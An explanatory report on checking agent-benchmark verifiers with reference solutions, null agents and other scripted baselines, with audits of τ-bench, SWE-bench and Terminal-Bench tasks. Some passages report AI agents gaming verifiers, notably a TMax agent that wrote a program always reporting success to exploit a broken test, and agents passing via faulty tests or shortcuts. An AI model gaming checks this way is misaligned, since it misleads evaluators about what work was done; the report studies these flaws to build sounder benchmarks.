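# Scripted baselines and model runs in agent benchmarks: what reference, random and policy-blind scripts show about a verifier

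## What a verifier, a script and a model policy are

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to do things such as run commands on a computer, look up an order or change a booking. An agent benchmark is a set of tasks for these agents and a way of scoring their performance. The usual score is the share of tasks the agent completes.

Scoring an agent benchmark is harder than scoring a multiple-choice test because a run can end in an altered database, a repository with edited files or a long conversation with a customer. The benchmark therefore needs a verifier, a program or judge that accepts or rejects the finished run. Verifiers have bugs, so before running a model, builders can run scripts whose behaviour they know in advance and check that the verdicts are correct. These checks take little effort and catch many bugs, but they do not show how well the verifier will judge a real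 model, whose mistakes and solutions the builders may not have anticipated.

### From task to verdict

The environment is everything in which the agent acts: the tasks, the tools, the starting state and the rules. For example, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a customer-service benchmark with a shop and an airline. The shop has a database of 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent can reach the database only through 15 tools, seven of which change it. The agent also gets a document with the shop's rules, and a second language model plays the customer. Each of the 115 shop tasks includes instructions for the simulated customer and a list of the correct changes to the database, both hidden from the agent.

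The tools enforce some of the rules. If the agent charges a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. The tools don't enforce others, such as the airline's baggage allowance, which depends on membership and cabin class. The agent has to fill in the number of paid bags itself. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which describes a benchmark of business workflows, also distinguishes operations that the agent can technically call from those that the organisation permits.

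In a run, the agent receives the task and acts on the starting state. Its messages and tool calls form the trajectory, which leaves the environment in a final state. The verifier receives some of this material and returns a verdict. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes how the amount it receives varies between benchmarks. On τ²-bench, the successor of τ-bench, the verifier gets the messages and the database before and after the run. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, it gets only the files that the agent left behind. The trajectory is easier to fake than the final state, since an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it. But the final state doesn't show whether the agent failed to ask a question it should have asked.

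The harness is the software that starts the environment, connects the agent and calls the verifier. In Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the harness starts a container (an isolated software environment) for each task, logs the agent's actions and checks the container's state. Harbor is a later version of the Terminal-Bench framework, and its documentation page *Differences from Terminal-Bench* describes each task as a folder. One file holds the instruction, a subfolder defines the environment, a script named solve.sh holds a solution, and a script named test.sh runs the tests and typically writes a 1 or a 0 to a reward file. The older layout was looser, and developers sometimes accidentally copied the tests into the agent's container.

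"Harness" here means the evaluation harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this from the agent harness, or scaffold, which is the code around a model that feeds it inputs and executes its tool calls.

### A refund desk with 100 tasks

The rest of this report uses an invented example, a small version of τ-bench. A shop runs a refund desk, and the benchmark has 100 tasks. In each task, a customer asks for a refund on one order. The agent has one tool to read the order and another to pay a refund, and it replies to the customer in writing. Whether a refund is due under the shop's rules depends, for instance, on how long ago the order arrived. The verifier accepts a run if the final database is identical to the expected one, and it does not check the conversation.

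The right answer is to pay in 60 tasks and to refuse in the other 40, where the database should not change. Real benchmarks have such tasks too. Zhang and colleagues found that the reference solution leaves the database unchanged in 24 of 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench.

### Kinds of verifier

Some older benchmarks compared the agent's actions with a reference sequence, which penalises any agent that takes a different route. *WebArena* (2023), a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, instead checked whether the result achieved the goal. Most verifiers now take a similar approach, though they differ in what they inspect.

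The refund desk's verifier compares states. This is fast and does not depend on the agent's wording or route, but each task must have a single correct end state. To ensure this, Yao and colleagues rewrote the customer's instructions until only one outcome was possible, and ran each shop task more than 40 times with a model to find tasks with suspiciously low success rates. They still warn that a full reward may be necessary but not sufficient for success, because the agent might process a return without the customer's explicit confirmation. If a task has several correct end states, comparing the result with only one of them rejects the others. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ask builders to list every state that a successful agent could reach, and to include parts of the state that should not change.

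For programming tasks the verifier usually runs unit tests, small programs that call the agent's code and check what it returns. SWE-bench Verified uses them to check patches for real bug reports from open-source projects. A patch passes if the tests that used to fail now succeed and the others still do. The tests can reject correct patches or accept wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues recount that 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified came from the remainder, and a year later 26 of them still had tests that accepted wrong patches.

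String matching suits questions with a short answer. *WebChoreArena* (2025) follows WebArena in using an exact match, a looser check that the expected string occurs somewhere in the answer, and a fuzzy match in which a language model decides whether two answers mean the same. Exact matching can reject correct answers. Anthropic reports a benchmark that penalised "96.12" because the key held "96.124991…". After researchers fixed this and other faults and moved to a less restrictive scaffold, one model's score rose from 42% to 95%, though Anthropic does not say how much each change contributed. The looser check can accept an answer that lists every possibility, because the list includes the right one.

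The last kind is a model judge, a language model that reads the answer or the whole trajectory and applies written criteria. It can handle paraphrase and open-ended work, but it also makes errors. Zhang and colleagues tested the judge of MCP-Atlas, which scores all 500 tasks they examined. When given identical input twice, at the setting meant to remove randomness, the judge changed its verdict on 72 tasks. It rejected a correct paraphrase on 47. Its instructions allow numbers to be off by five percent, but it failed values that were four percent off on 100 tasks and passed values that were six percent off on 40. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) found that its verifiers agreed with human labels less well on the process of a run than on the outcome, in all three settings tested.

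### False acceptance and false rejection

Suppose a model runs once on each of the 100 refund tasks, and a careful person reads every run and finds that 70 succeeded. The verifier's verdicts might compare with that person's findings as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Run truly succeeded (70)** | 63 correct acceptances | 7 false rejections |
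| **Run truly failed (30)** | 3 false acceptances | 27 correct rejections |

The verifier could falsely reject a run in which the agent pays the right sum in two instalments when the expected database holds one payment. It could also falsely accept a run in which the agent correctly pays nothing but tells the customer that the money is on its way.

The false rejection rate is the share of truly successful runs that the verifier rejects, here 7 of 70, or 10%. The false acceptance rate is the share of truly failed runs that it accepts, here 3 of 30, also 10%. The published score would be 66%, although the true success rate is 70%. Both rates apply only to this combination of verifier and policy, because another model would succeed and fail in different ways.

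The false rejection rate is the share of successful runs that the verifier rejects. It is easy to confuse with the share of rejections that are wrong. In the table above, the first is 10% and the second is about 21% (7 of 34). *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the second. It audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures and found that the agent had done the task in 16 of them, or 10.7%. Calculating the false rejection rate would also require the number of successful runs that the verifier accepted, and the sample contains no accepted runs. For the same reason, as Dong and colleagues point out, the audit gives no estimate of false acceptance.

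Neither rate means much alone, because a verifier can avoid all false rejections by accepting everything, or all false acceptances by rejecting everything. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 19 language models write verifiers for 222 tasks and combined the two rates into one score. The score adds the percentage of correct solutions that a verifier accepts (100 minus the false rejection rate) to the percentage of incorrect ones that it rejects (100 minus the false acceptance rate), then subtracts 100. A verifier that always gives the same verdict scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100. On tasks that depend on the state of the environment, verifiers written by GPT-5.6-sol accepted none of the deliberate attacks, but they also accepted only 23.0% of the correct solutions.

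Verifiers that ship with benchmarks seem to be too lenient more often than too strict. Zhang and colleagues used a model to look for defects in the 82 task evaluators of the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, then had a second model try to refute each one. Of the 158 suspected defects that remained, 91 made the evaluator too lenient and 29 too strict. Zhang and colleagues confirmed only 36 by running a counterexample, so the proportions are more trustworthy than the totals, but even the proportions depend on what the auditing model was good at spotting.

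### Whether success requires the ability

A benchmark can measure the wrong thing even if its verifier returns the right verdict on every run. Zhu and colleagues therefore separate two conditions, both of which must hold for a score to be evidence of ability. Outcome validity means that a run gets a positive verdict if and only if it succeeds at the task. Task validity means that an agent succeeds at the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

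Some wrong patches pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified, which is a failure of outcome validity. Task validity fails when a task has a shortcut or when a capable agent cannot succeed at it. Dong and colleagues found tasks that a capable agent could not complete in 7 of their 150 runs. One desktop task required the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery.

The refusals at the refund desk show that the two conditions can be hard to separate. A script that closes the conversation at once leaves the database as it should be in all 40 refusal tasks. If success means only that no wrong refund went out, the verifier's verdict is correct, and the fault lies in the task, which can be passed without reading the order. If success also means telling the customer about the refusal, the same run is a false acceptance. Zhu and colleagues found this flaw in τ-bench and classify it both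 ways. They use it as their example of broken task validity when they define the term, and later list it as a violation of two checks on outcomes. I don't think either classification is a mistake, because the answer depends on what the builders count as success. That is a good reason to write down the definition before testing anything.

A shortcut in a benchmark remains a flaw even when current models don't use it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) examined AutoLab, a benchmark in which 24 tasks had shortcuts that let an agent score without doing the work. Several agents solved such tasks without using the shortcuts. The verdicts on those runs did not reveal the shortcuts, which remained available to later agents.

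### Scripts, models and two senses of "policy"

In research on agents that learn by trial and error, a policy is whatever chooses the actions, however simple. oasys-mas' *Baselines*, a page of software documentation, calls an agent that never acts a "no-op policy". In customer service, the word means an organisation's written rules, and *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) uses it for the rules and procedures that govern the agent in a domain such as retail. Both senses are standard, and both apply to an agent that handles a shop's refunds. From here on, "policy" alone means whatever chooses the actions, and "deployment policy" means the shop's rules.

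A scripted baseline is a fixed program that runs in place of a model. This report discusses three kinds. The first is the reference solution, which completes the task in a way known to be correct, usually with information the agent lacks, such as which refunds are due. The second includes the null agent, which ends each task without doing anything, and the random policy, which chooses at random from the available actions. The third is the policy-blind baseline, which acts without reading the deployment policy, for example by approving every refund.

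Many builders call the reference solution the "oracle", as Harbor does, but Dong and colleagues use "oracle" for the verifier. "Policy-blind" has no settled use. The closest match may be an experiment in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), which ran models with and without an organisation's rules in the prompt. In both conditions, however, the models lacked facts they needed to apply the rules, such as which file was restricted to the personnel department. A policy-blind script at the refund desk could look up every fact needed to apply the rules and would still approve the refund.

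A model policy is a language model together with its scaffold. Its runs vary even when the task and starting state stay the same. Yao and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks in a single attempt, but had only about a 25% chance of completing the same task in eight out of eight attempts. A bigger difficulty for the builder of a verifier is that, while someone who writes a script to pay the correct refund knows the correct verdict before the run, the verdict on a model's run has to be worked out afterward.

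## Running the reference solution

The builder of the refund desk knows which 60 customers should get refunds and which 40 should not, so they can write a script meant to do each task correctly and check whether the verifier accepts it. If it does, at least one way of doing the task earns the point. A rejection means that something in the benchmark or the script is broken, which is better to learn from a script than from a model's low score.

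### The procedure

The builder writes a solution for every task, runs it through the harness that will later run the models, and repeats the run from a fresh starting state. The verifier must accept the solution every time. Calling the verifier directly on a hand-made final state would miss many faults, such as a container that fails to start, a tool that times out, or a test script that writes its reward file to the wrong folder.

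Terminal-Bench has this check built in. Version 2.0 has 89 hand-written, human-verified tasks, each with an oracle solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). Harbor runs that solution as if it were an agent. Harbor's *Core Concepts* defines an agent as a program that completes tasks, so a script can be one. The "Oracle agent" copies the task's solution folder into the container and executes solve.sh. The harness then copies in the tests, which produce a reward just as they would for a model. To check the whole benchmark, a user runs much the same command as for a model, but with "oracle" as the agent. Harbor's *Running Terminal-Bench* also uses this run to test a new installation.

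Other command-line benchmarks have added to the procedure. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, runs the oracle check each time an author changes a task, and human reviewers see only the tasks that pass. The reviewers still rejected about 25% of these, though some of their criteria, such as realism and overlap with existing tasks, are unrelated to the verifier. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) gives partial credit, so it requires the reference to reproducibly earn the full score of 1.0 on all hidden test cases. For the most carefully checked part of *TerminalWorld* (2026), reviewers entered the container and executed the reference one step at a time, repairing the environment where necessary. They also confirmed that the instruction states everything the tests require, which no script can confirm.

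At the refund desk, the script for a payment task reads the order, calls the refund tool with the right sum and writes to the customer. The script for a refusal task reads the order and tells the customer that no refund is due. The builder should expect the verifier to accept the scripts for all 100 tasks. If it accepts only 97, three tasks need repair, even though 97 would be an excellent result for a model.

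### How closely the reference resembles an agent

A reference solution can have more power than an agent, more knowledge, or both. What its acceptance proves depends on these advantages.

The easiest reference solution to write sets the end state directly. At the refund desk, it would insert the refund into the database without calling the refund tool. If the verifier accepts, the builder knows that the verifier and harness work and that some end state counts as success, but not whether an agent can reach that state. If the refund tool has a limit of $200 and one customer is due $250, the direct script will pass and every agent will fail.

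A better reference uses only the agent's tools, but its author already knows the answer. The script calls the refund tool for the right order with the right sum, and the tool would now block any refund over the $200 limit. Acceptance therefore shows that a sequence of available actions leads to success, but not whether an agent could work out which sequence to choose. If the order tool doesn't show when an order arrived, the script still pays the right customers because its author looked up the dates while building the benchmark.

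On a command-line benchmark, an agent can usually do anything that the script does, so the main concern is whether the script relies on knowledge that only its author has. Bercovich (2026), in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, a guide based on his work as a Terminal-Bench reviewer, looks for solutions that jump straight to the answer. If a task involves a faulty system, he wants the script to run the commands that would reveal the fault before it applies the repair. A script that skips this step may depend on facts that appear nowhere in the instruction or the environment. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) traces many such tasks to authors who built them with an AI's help and then removed pieces of the solution, without evidence that anyone could reconstruct them.

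The most demanding reference is a person or planner with the same information, tools and budget as the agent. If they succeed, the task is solvable under the conditions in which the benchmark tests models. Most readers of a benchmark score assume this, but it takes the most work to establish, since a person has to attempt the task without seeing the answer. A script that already contains the right commands may finish in a minute, but that is little evidence that a ten-minute budget is enough for someone who has to find them.

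The planner in AIProbe, a tool for testing robots and other autonomous systems, falls between the second and third kinds. Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025) explain it in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* with a grid on which an agent must reach a goal without stepping on lava. If the agent fails, it may have chosen badly, or the lava may block every path. The planner searches for a safe path using the agent's own moves. It has no description of what each move does, so it tries sequences of moves in a simulator, observes where they lead and backtracks from dead ends. AIProbe attributes the failure to the agent if the planner finds a safe path, and to the environment if no safe path exists.

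The planner has an advantage over a script because it doesn't need an author who knows the answer. But it can undo moves in the simulator, while an agent handling refunds can't undo a payment. A successful search therefore proves that a route exists, but not that an agent could find it in one attempt. A failed search doesn't prove that no route exists, because the planner stops at a maximum depth and may miss a longer one.

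Limits on information can matter even when every action is available. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that act on stored facts, such as a customer's address from two months ago. In some tasks the fact is still true, and in others it has changed. An agent can't tell which is the case until it checks, so even an ideal agent must begin the same way in both. A reference that knows the true address would make this look like a mistake. Wang and colleagues use such a reference only to audit the tasks and score parts of their system. To judge decisions, they compute the best possible plan from the information available to the system they are testing.

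A successful model run can also serve as a reference. Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, whose audit of Terminal-Bench 3 appears below, count a pass by an ordinary agent as evidence that a task can be solved. This takes little extra work once the model runs exist, but it depends on the verifier, so someone still has to read the run to check that the model didn't pass by exploiting a faulty test.

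### What a rejection can mean

Abundant AI's *Task Criteria*, a guide for writers of command-line tasks, lists two common reasons for a failed oracle run. The task's author may have broken the harness, for instance by leaving out a software package, or the solution itself may be wrong, which the guide calls the hardest problem to fix. Once the builder has ruled out both, four explanations remain.

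A task may be unsolvable. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) describe one such task in TMax, a large collection of synthetic environments for training agents. The server accepts uploaded files only in a particular web-form format, but the test sends the file as raw data and expects the server to accept it, so no correct solution can pass.

The verifier may be too strict. In another TMax task, the agent must configure a web server to listen on the address 127.0.0.1:8080. The test searches the configuration file for a line that contains only the port number, 8080, and misses the line with the full address. A reference that follows the instruction exactly would fail the test and expose the problem, but if the task's author happens to write the shorter line, the reference passes and the problem goes unnoticed.

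The environment may have changed since the reference solution last worked. Suppose the refund desk accepts returns for 30 days after delivery, and the order tool calculates an order's age from today's date. A customer whose order arrived 20 days before the benchmark's release is due a refund on release day, but not two weeks later. A verifier that checks for a refund will by then reject an agent that correctly refuses one. Updates to software packages and websites can cause similar failures, so a reference solution that once passed needs to be rerun before each round of model tests.

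The last possibility is an unstable test, which gives different results for the same solution. For example, a program may need a few seconds to start, and on a busy machine the test may check for it too early.

The builder can tell these explanations apart by first checking the final state. If it satisfies the instruction but the verifier rejects it, the fault is in the verifier. Repeating the run unchanged will show whether the fault is constant, though a rare one may take many runs to appear. If the final state is wrong, running the script on a saved copy of the old environment will show whether something has changed. Bercovich recommends running the oracle, entering the container and executing the tests by hand, which makes the cause much easier to see.

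A task can still be solvable when its reference solution fails. *What Counts as the Same Task?* (2026) tested this on 16 small tasks in areas such as payments and calendar booking. Each task had a main route and an approved backup route, and each came in six versions. An exhaustive search found that 64 of the 96 versions could still be completed, but the reference solution worked on only 32 of these. In the other 32, the main route had been renamed or no longer worked, while the backup still led to the right outcome. Deleting every version on which the reference failed would therefore have removed half of the valid ones. A reference solution can also keep working after someone changes what counts as success, so a pass does not prove that the task is still the same.

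If the reference solution isn't run, a broken task can be mistaken for a very hard one, because both produce a score of zero. In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) examined the production record of Terminal-Bench 3 and found 125 tasks that no agent had solved honestly. The reference solution also failed on 14 of them. In another 8, at least half of the agents' failures came from infrastructure. On one of these tasks, all 18 ordinary attempts ended in an infrastructure failure before the agent had done any substantial work.

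### How many times to run it

A single acceptance is weak evidence that a test is stable. If the verifier rejects a correct solution with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing at least one rejection in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 5%, the chance in 10 runs is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The builder would need about 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a rejection.

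| Chance of rejection per run | 1 run | 3 runs | 10 runs | 59 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 1% | 3% | 10% | 45% |
| **5%** | 5% | 14% | 40% | 95% |
| **20%** | 20% | 49% | 89% | over 99.9% |

By the same formula, at 95% confidence, 10 acceptances in a row let a builder rule out only failure rates above about 26%. After 59 in a row, the limit falls to about 5%.

A test that wrongly rejects 5% of correct runs limits every model's score. The effect is larger when a benchmark measures reliability, as τ-bench does by counting how often an agent completes the same task in all eight attempts. With such a test, even a perfect agent would pass all eight only 66% of the time.

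In practice, reference solutions are run far fewer than 59 times. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues kept 78 of the 125 unsolved tasks as credible candidates for real difficulty, partly because every recorded reference run had passed. However, 53 of the 78 had only one recorded reference run. Requiring at least two left 25 tasks, and two runs would still miss a 5% failure rate about 90% of the time.

Scripts need no model, so repeating them often takes little compute, but some environments are slow. In Bercovich's task, the agent installs Windows XP inside a simulated computer, which alone takes 30 to 60 minutes. Running the reference solution 59 times in sequence would take 30 to 59 hours. A sensible compromise is to run every reference about ten times and save the long series for tasks that depend on timing, networks or chance.

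The arithmetic also assumes that the runs are independent. Ten runs in one afternoon share the same date, machine and network, and may all pass for the same reason. The reference solution to the refund task with the 30-day limit would pass all ten, then fail every run two weeks later. Spreading the runs over different days and machines will find faults of this kind that a longer series on one machine would miss.

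Repeating a failed run until it passes, and recording only the pass, hides the intermittent faults that repeated runs are meant to reveal. A test that fails one run in 20 will nearly always pass on the second try. The builder should either remove the source of the variation or loosen the test until correct solutions pass reliably.

Loosening a test may let it accept bad solutions. Bercovich ran one of his tasks 25 times. The task trains a program to represent words as lists of numbers, so that subtracting "woman" from "queen" and adding "man" should give something close to "king". The word "king" was always among the 75 closest results, but its position varied from 1 to 40. Requiring a place in the top ten would therefore have rejected some runs of the same solution. Accepting any place in the top 75 would have passed all 25 runs, but it might also have passed a poorly trained program. Bercovich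 writes that he was never satisfied with the test.

### Correct solutions that the tests reject

Even a stable reference tests only one correct solution. Yao, Pang and colleagues describe a TMax task in which the agent had to repair a text-processing program. Two tests checked the program's output, and a third searched the source code for a particular function name that did not appear in the instruction. One agent used a different function that worked at least as well and produced correct output, but it received no reward. Any reference that used the expected function would have passed all three tests.

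SWE-bench has the same problem on a larger scale. The reference patch and new tests for each bug both come from the pull request (a proposed set of code changes) that fixed it, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. The benchmark groups its tests by their results before and after the fix, so the reference patch helps define the groups and passes every test by construction. This result doesn't show whether the tests would accept other correct patches.

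OpenAI audited the 138 of 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. They found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct patch did not need. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had not mentioned, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

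One of these tasks concerns Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The original developer's fix added a function called get_annotation, which the tests import by name. The task description doesn't mention this function, so a patch that fixes the bug another way fails before the tests begin. In another task, the tests cover all three bugs that the original pull request fixed in a mathematics library, but the description covers only one.

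The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a model often failed them, and unfair tests are one reason for failure. The figure corresponds to about 82 tasks. If the other 362 were all sound, the share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark would be about 16%, but it could be higher because OpenAI did not audit them.

Tests that follow the reference too closely can also reward a model for remembering it. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors had considered almost impossible. In one task, the tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the description does not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes.

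OpenAI initially recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter selected 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these under human supervision and judged 200 to be broken, while a separate group of engineers, with five people on each task, judged 249 to be broken. Neither group reviewed the other 445 tasks, so the estimate could be too low.

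Some of these 30% have tests that are too lenient rather than too strict, covering so little of the requested feature that an incomplete patch can pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%, so they must have passed some of the broken tasks if the estimate is right. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, describes an independent audit of the full set and classifies 15 to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests. This category is narrower than OpenAI's "broken", so the two results are compatible.

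OpenAI explains that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change and have no reason to make the tests fair to someone who solves the problem differently. Benchmark builders who write tests while looking at their own solution can also write tests that reject other correct solutions. One remedy is to add a second correct solution that uses a different method. Bercovich suggests converting the log of an agent's run into an alternative solve.sh and stepping through it. At the refund desk, a second script could pay the right sum in two instalments, and the verifier would reject it.

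The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns, in its account of filtering training tasks, that a reference solution can hide faults in the environment as well as in the tests. For instance, the solution folder might include a package that the environment should have provided, so the script works even though every agent has to do without that package.

### When the reference and the verifier share a mistake

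The check is weakest when the verifier and the reference come from the same source. Suppose the builder of the refund desk writes a function that checks whether a refund is due, but mistakenly counts the 30 days from dispatch instead of delivery. The reference uses this function to select which customers to pay, and the verifier uses it to calculate the expected database. All 100 references pass on every run, while a model that counts the days correctly loses points. The same can happen without shared code if one person misreads the rule and writes both programs. If the builder saves the database that the reference produces as the expected result, the reference can fail only if its result varies between runs.

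Yao, Pang and colleagues describe an extreme case. The agent received a program that was supposed to check whether a software version meets a condition, such as "1.0.0 or later", and had to write a replacement. The tests compared the replacement with the original program. The original was broken and reported success on every input the agent tried, including version 0.9.0 with the condition "1.0.0 or later". The agent noticed this, wrote a program that always reports success, and earned full reward.

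If the author had used the supplied program as the reference solution, the check would have passed, because it would have compared the program with itself. A reference that really compared version numbers would have given different results from the original on any test with a false condition, and the resulting rejection would have led the author to the fault.

A shared mistake can also make a verifier reject correct work. In another TMax task, the agent had to find the last video frame at or before a given time. The verifier's reference program searched an unsorted list with a method that requires sorted data, and for one query it returned 97 when the right answer was 120. The agent sorted the list first, answered 120 and received no reward. In a third task, the test contained the number 0.664815, but the formula in the instruction gives 0.664799, and the difference was large enough to fail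 a correct answer.

The best protection is a solution by someone who has seen only the instruction and the environment. At the refund desk, a colleague who had read only the shop's rules would count the 30 days from delivery, and the verifier would reject some of their refunds on the first run. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues also recommend independent solutions, and note that repeated runs of the same script cannot replace them. The builder should also work out some expected results by hand, including cases where the right answer is "no". A few such cases would have exposed the broken version program immediately. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) changes one part of a working reference and confirms that the verifier now rejects it. This also helps, but it will not reveal a misreading that the reference and the verifier share.

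## Running agents that do nothing or act at random

A reference solution shows whether the verifier accepts correct work. The builder also needs to run a null agent, which does nothing, to check whether the verifier rejects a run in which no work was done. If the null agent passes a task, the builder has to find out why. A random policy's score shows how easily an agent can pass by luck, but it reveals much less about the verifier than many people expect.

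### How to run a null agent

The builder runs the null agent on every task, through the same harness as the models, and lists the tasks where the verifier accepts the result. The script behaves the same way every time, so one run per task is enough unless a model plays the customer or judges the result. The expected score is zero. A builder who expects a higher score should write it down, with the reason, before the run.

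The script must end each run in a way that the harness counts as finished. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) describes a τ²-bench experiment that cut conversations off after a fixed number of turns. The evaluator scores a conversation only if the agent or the customer ended it, so these conversations scored zero regardless of what the agent had done. The only exception was a handoff to a human, which itself ends the conversation. Programs trained on these scores then chose the same action in all 6,771 decisions, as if they had learned nothing.

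A null agent that stays silent until the time limit could also score a meaningless zero. To rule this out, the builder can temporarily edit one task so that its starting state is also the correct final state, and confirm that the null agent passes it. A second null agent that sends a short message such as "Hello" is also worth running, since some harnesses may treat an empty message as a crash.

When the verifier passes the null agent, which does nothing, the starting state may already meet the goal, as when a task asks the agent to install a package that the container already includes. The right outcome may also be no change, as in the refusal tasks at the refund desk. Otherwise the fault is probably in the harness, which might give full marks by default when it finds nothing to score, or read a reward file left over from an earlier run. Running the null agent straight after the reference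 solution helps expose anything left over from that run, because the reference solution has just put the environment into the state that the verifier accepts.

### The null agent on τ-bench

In July 2025, Zhu and colleagues reported that a null agent, which returns immediately, passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks (19 of 50) and 6.0% of its retail tasks (about 7 of 115). In one airline task, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the booking, see that the ticket is non-refundable and decline. The verifier compares the final database with the expected one and, in some tasks, checks that the agent's reply contains required text. This task has no required text and the database should not change, so the null agent gets full credit.

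A second script, which output all the data in the database, passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. It passed everything that the null agent passed, because printing data doesn't change the database. It also passed one more airline task and about four more retail tasks. In these tasks the database must stay the same and the reply must contain a certain string, which was somewhere in the data the script printed. Some of the strings are very short. If the string is "4", a reply that lists the ten digits will pass.

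Zhu and colleagues compare the null agent's 38% with the 35% that the original τ-bench paper reports for an agent based on GPT-4o. But in the results table of the τ-bench code repository, Yao and colleagues list GPT-4o with tool calls at 42.0%, slightly ahead of the null agent. Models do much worse against the null agent on τ-bench's reliability measure, which requires success in every attempt, because a model's score falls as the number of attempts rises, while a script that always does the same thing keeps its score.

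| Agent on the airline tasks | One attempt | All of four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| **Null agent** | 38% | 38% |
| **Script that outputs all the data** | 40% | 40% |
| **GPT-4o with tool calls** | 42.0% | 20.0% |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024)** | 46.0% | 22.5% |

On this measure the null agent scored nearly twice as high as GPT-4o. GPT-4o presumably completed some tasks that required a change, so the result doesn't mean it would have done better by doing nothing on every task. But an agent that tries to help can make a wrong booking in a task where it should have done nothing, which the null agent can't do. A model can therefore score below the 38% that an agent gets for doing nothing.

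The retail result matters less because GPT-4o's success rate there was about ten times the null agent's. The results differ because a large share of the airline tasks call for a refusal, which the verifier could not distinguish from silence.

### The checklist that came out of the audit

Zhu and colleagues turned their findings from 17 widely used benchmarks into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of questions about a benchmark's tasks, its verifier and how its builders report results. They applied the checklist to ten of the 17. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in their reporting.

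Several checks test whether an agent can succeed without any ability. An answer should be too complex to guess, and a reply that lists every possible answer should fail. If the verifier compares states, a trivial or random change should be unlikely to produce the expected state. τ-bench failed all of these checks. WebArena's model judge had a related fault, accepting an empty reply as correct on tasks whose answer was "N/A".

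The checklist also asks builders to publish the scores of trivial agents. Of the ten benchmarks, only GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, met this condition, because its report included a search engine's score. A search engine is more capable than an agent that does nothing, so none of the ten reports included the score for doing nothing. If τ-bench's report had included that score, which takes one sentence, readers would have known about the benchmark's floor a year earlier.

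### What later versions of τ-bench changed

Several groups have since corrected τ-bench, though most of their published corrections concern other faults. *SABER* (2025) found contradictory booking rules in the airline tasks and ambiguous instructions in the retail tasks, such as an order to charge "the credit card" of a customer who has several. Its corrected set, τ-Bench Verified, covers the same range of tasks as the original. The *Benchmark* page of Princeton HAL, a leaderboard site at Princeton University, lists known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. The site also offers a version with only the other 26. Its reasons for excluding tasks include wrong answer keys, ambiguous descriptions and dates that have already passed, but not success without any action, so a null agent may still pass some of the 26.

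The successor, τ²-bench, appeared in June 2025, shortly before the audit. It kept the original checks on the database and on required text, and added others that a task can use. In one of these, a model judges whether a statement about the conversation is true, for instance that the agent diagnosed the cause of the problem.

τ²-bench also added a set of telephone-support tasks that rule out a null agent by design. A program builds each task from small faults, such as a phone left in airplane mode. Every fault comes with a function that creates it, a tool call that repairs it and a test of the final state. The program confirms that the tests pass after all the repairs and that the task remains unsolved until the last repair. This is stricter than a null-agent check, because it also shows that stopping partway through the known solution isn't enough.

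The next version, τ³-bench, came out on March 18, 2026, according to Barres, one of its authors. Sierra, which maintains the benchmark, says the new version corrects expected actions, clarifies tasks and tightens criteria, with many of the changes coming from outside audits. *MAD-OPD* (2026), which used the latest release in its tests, mentions more than 75 fixes to the airline and retail tasks.

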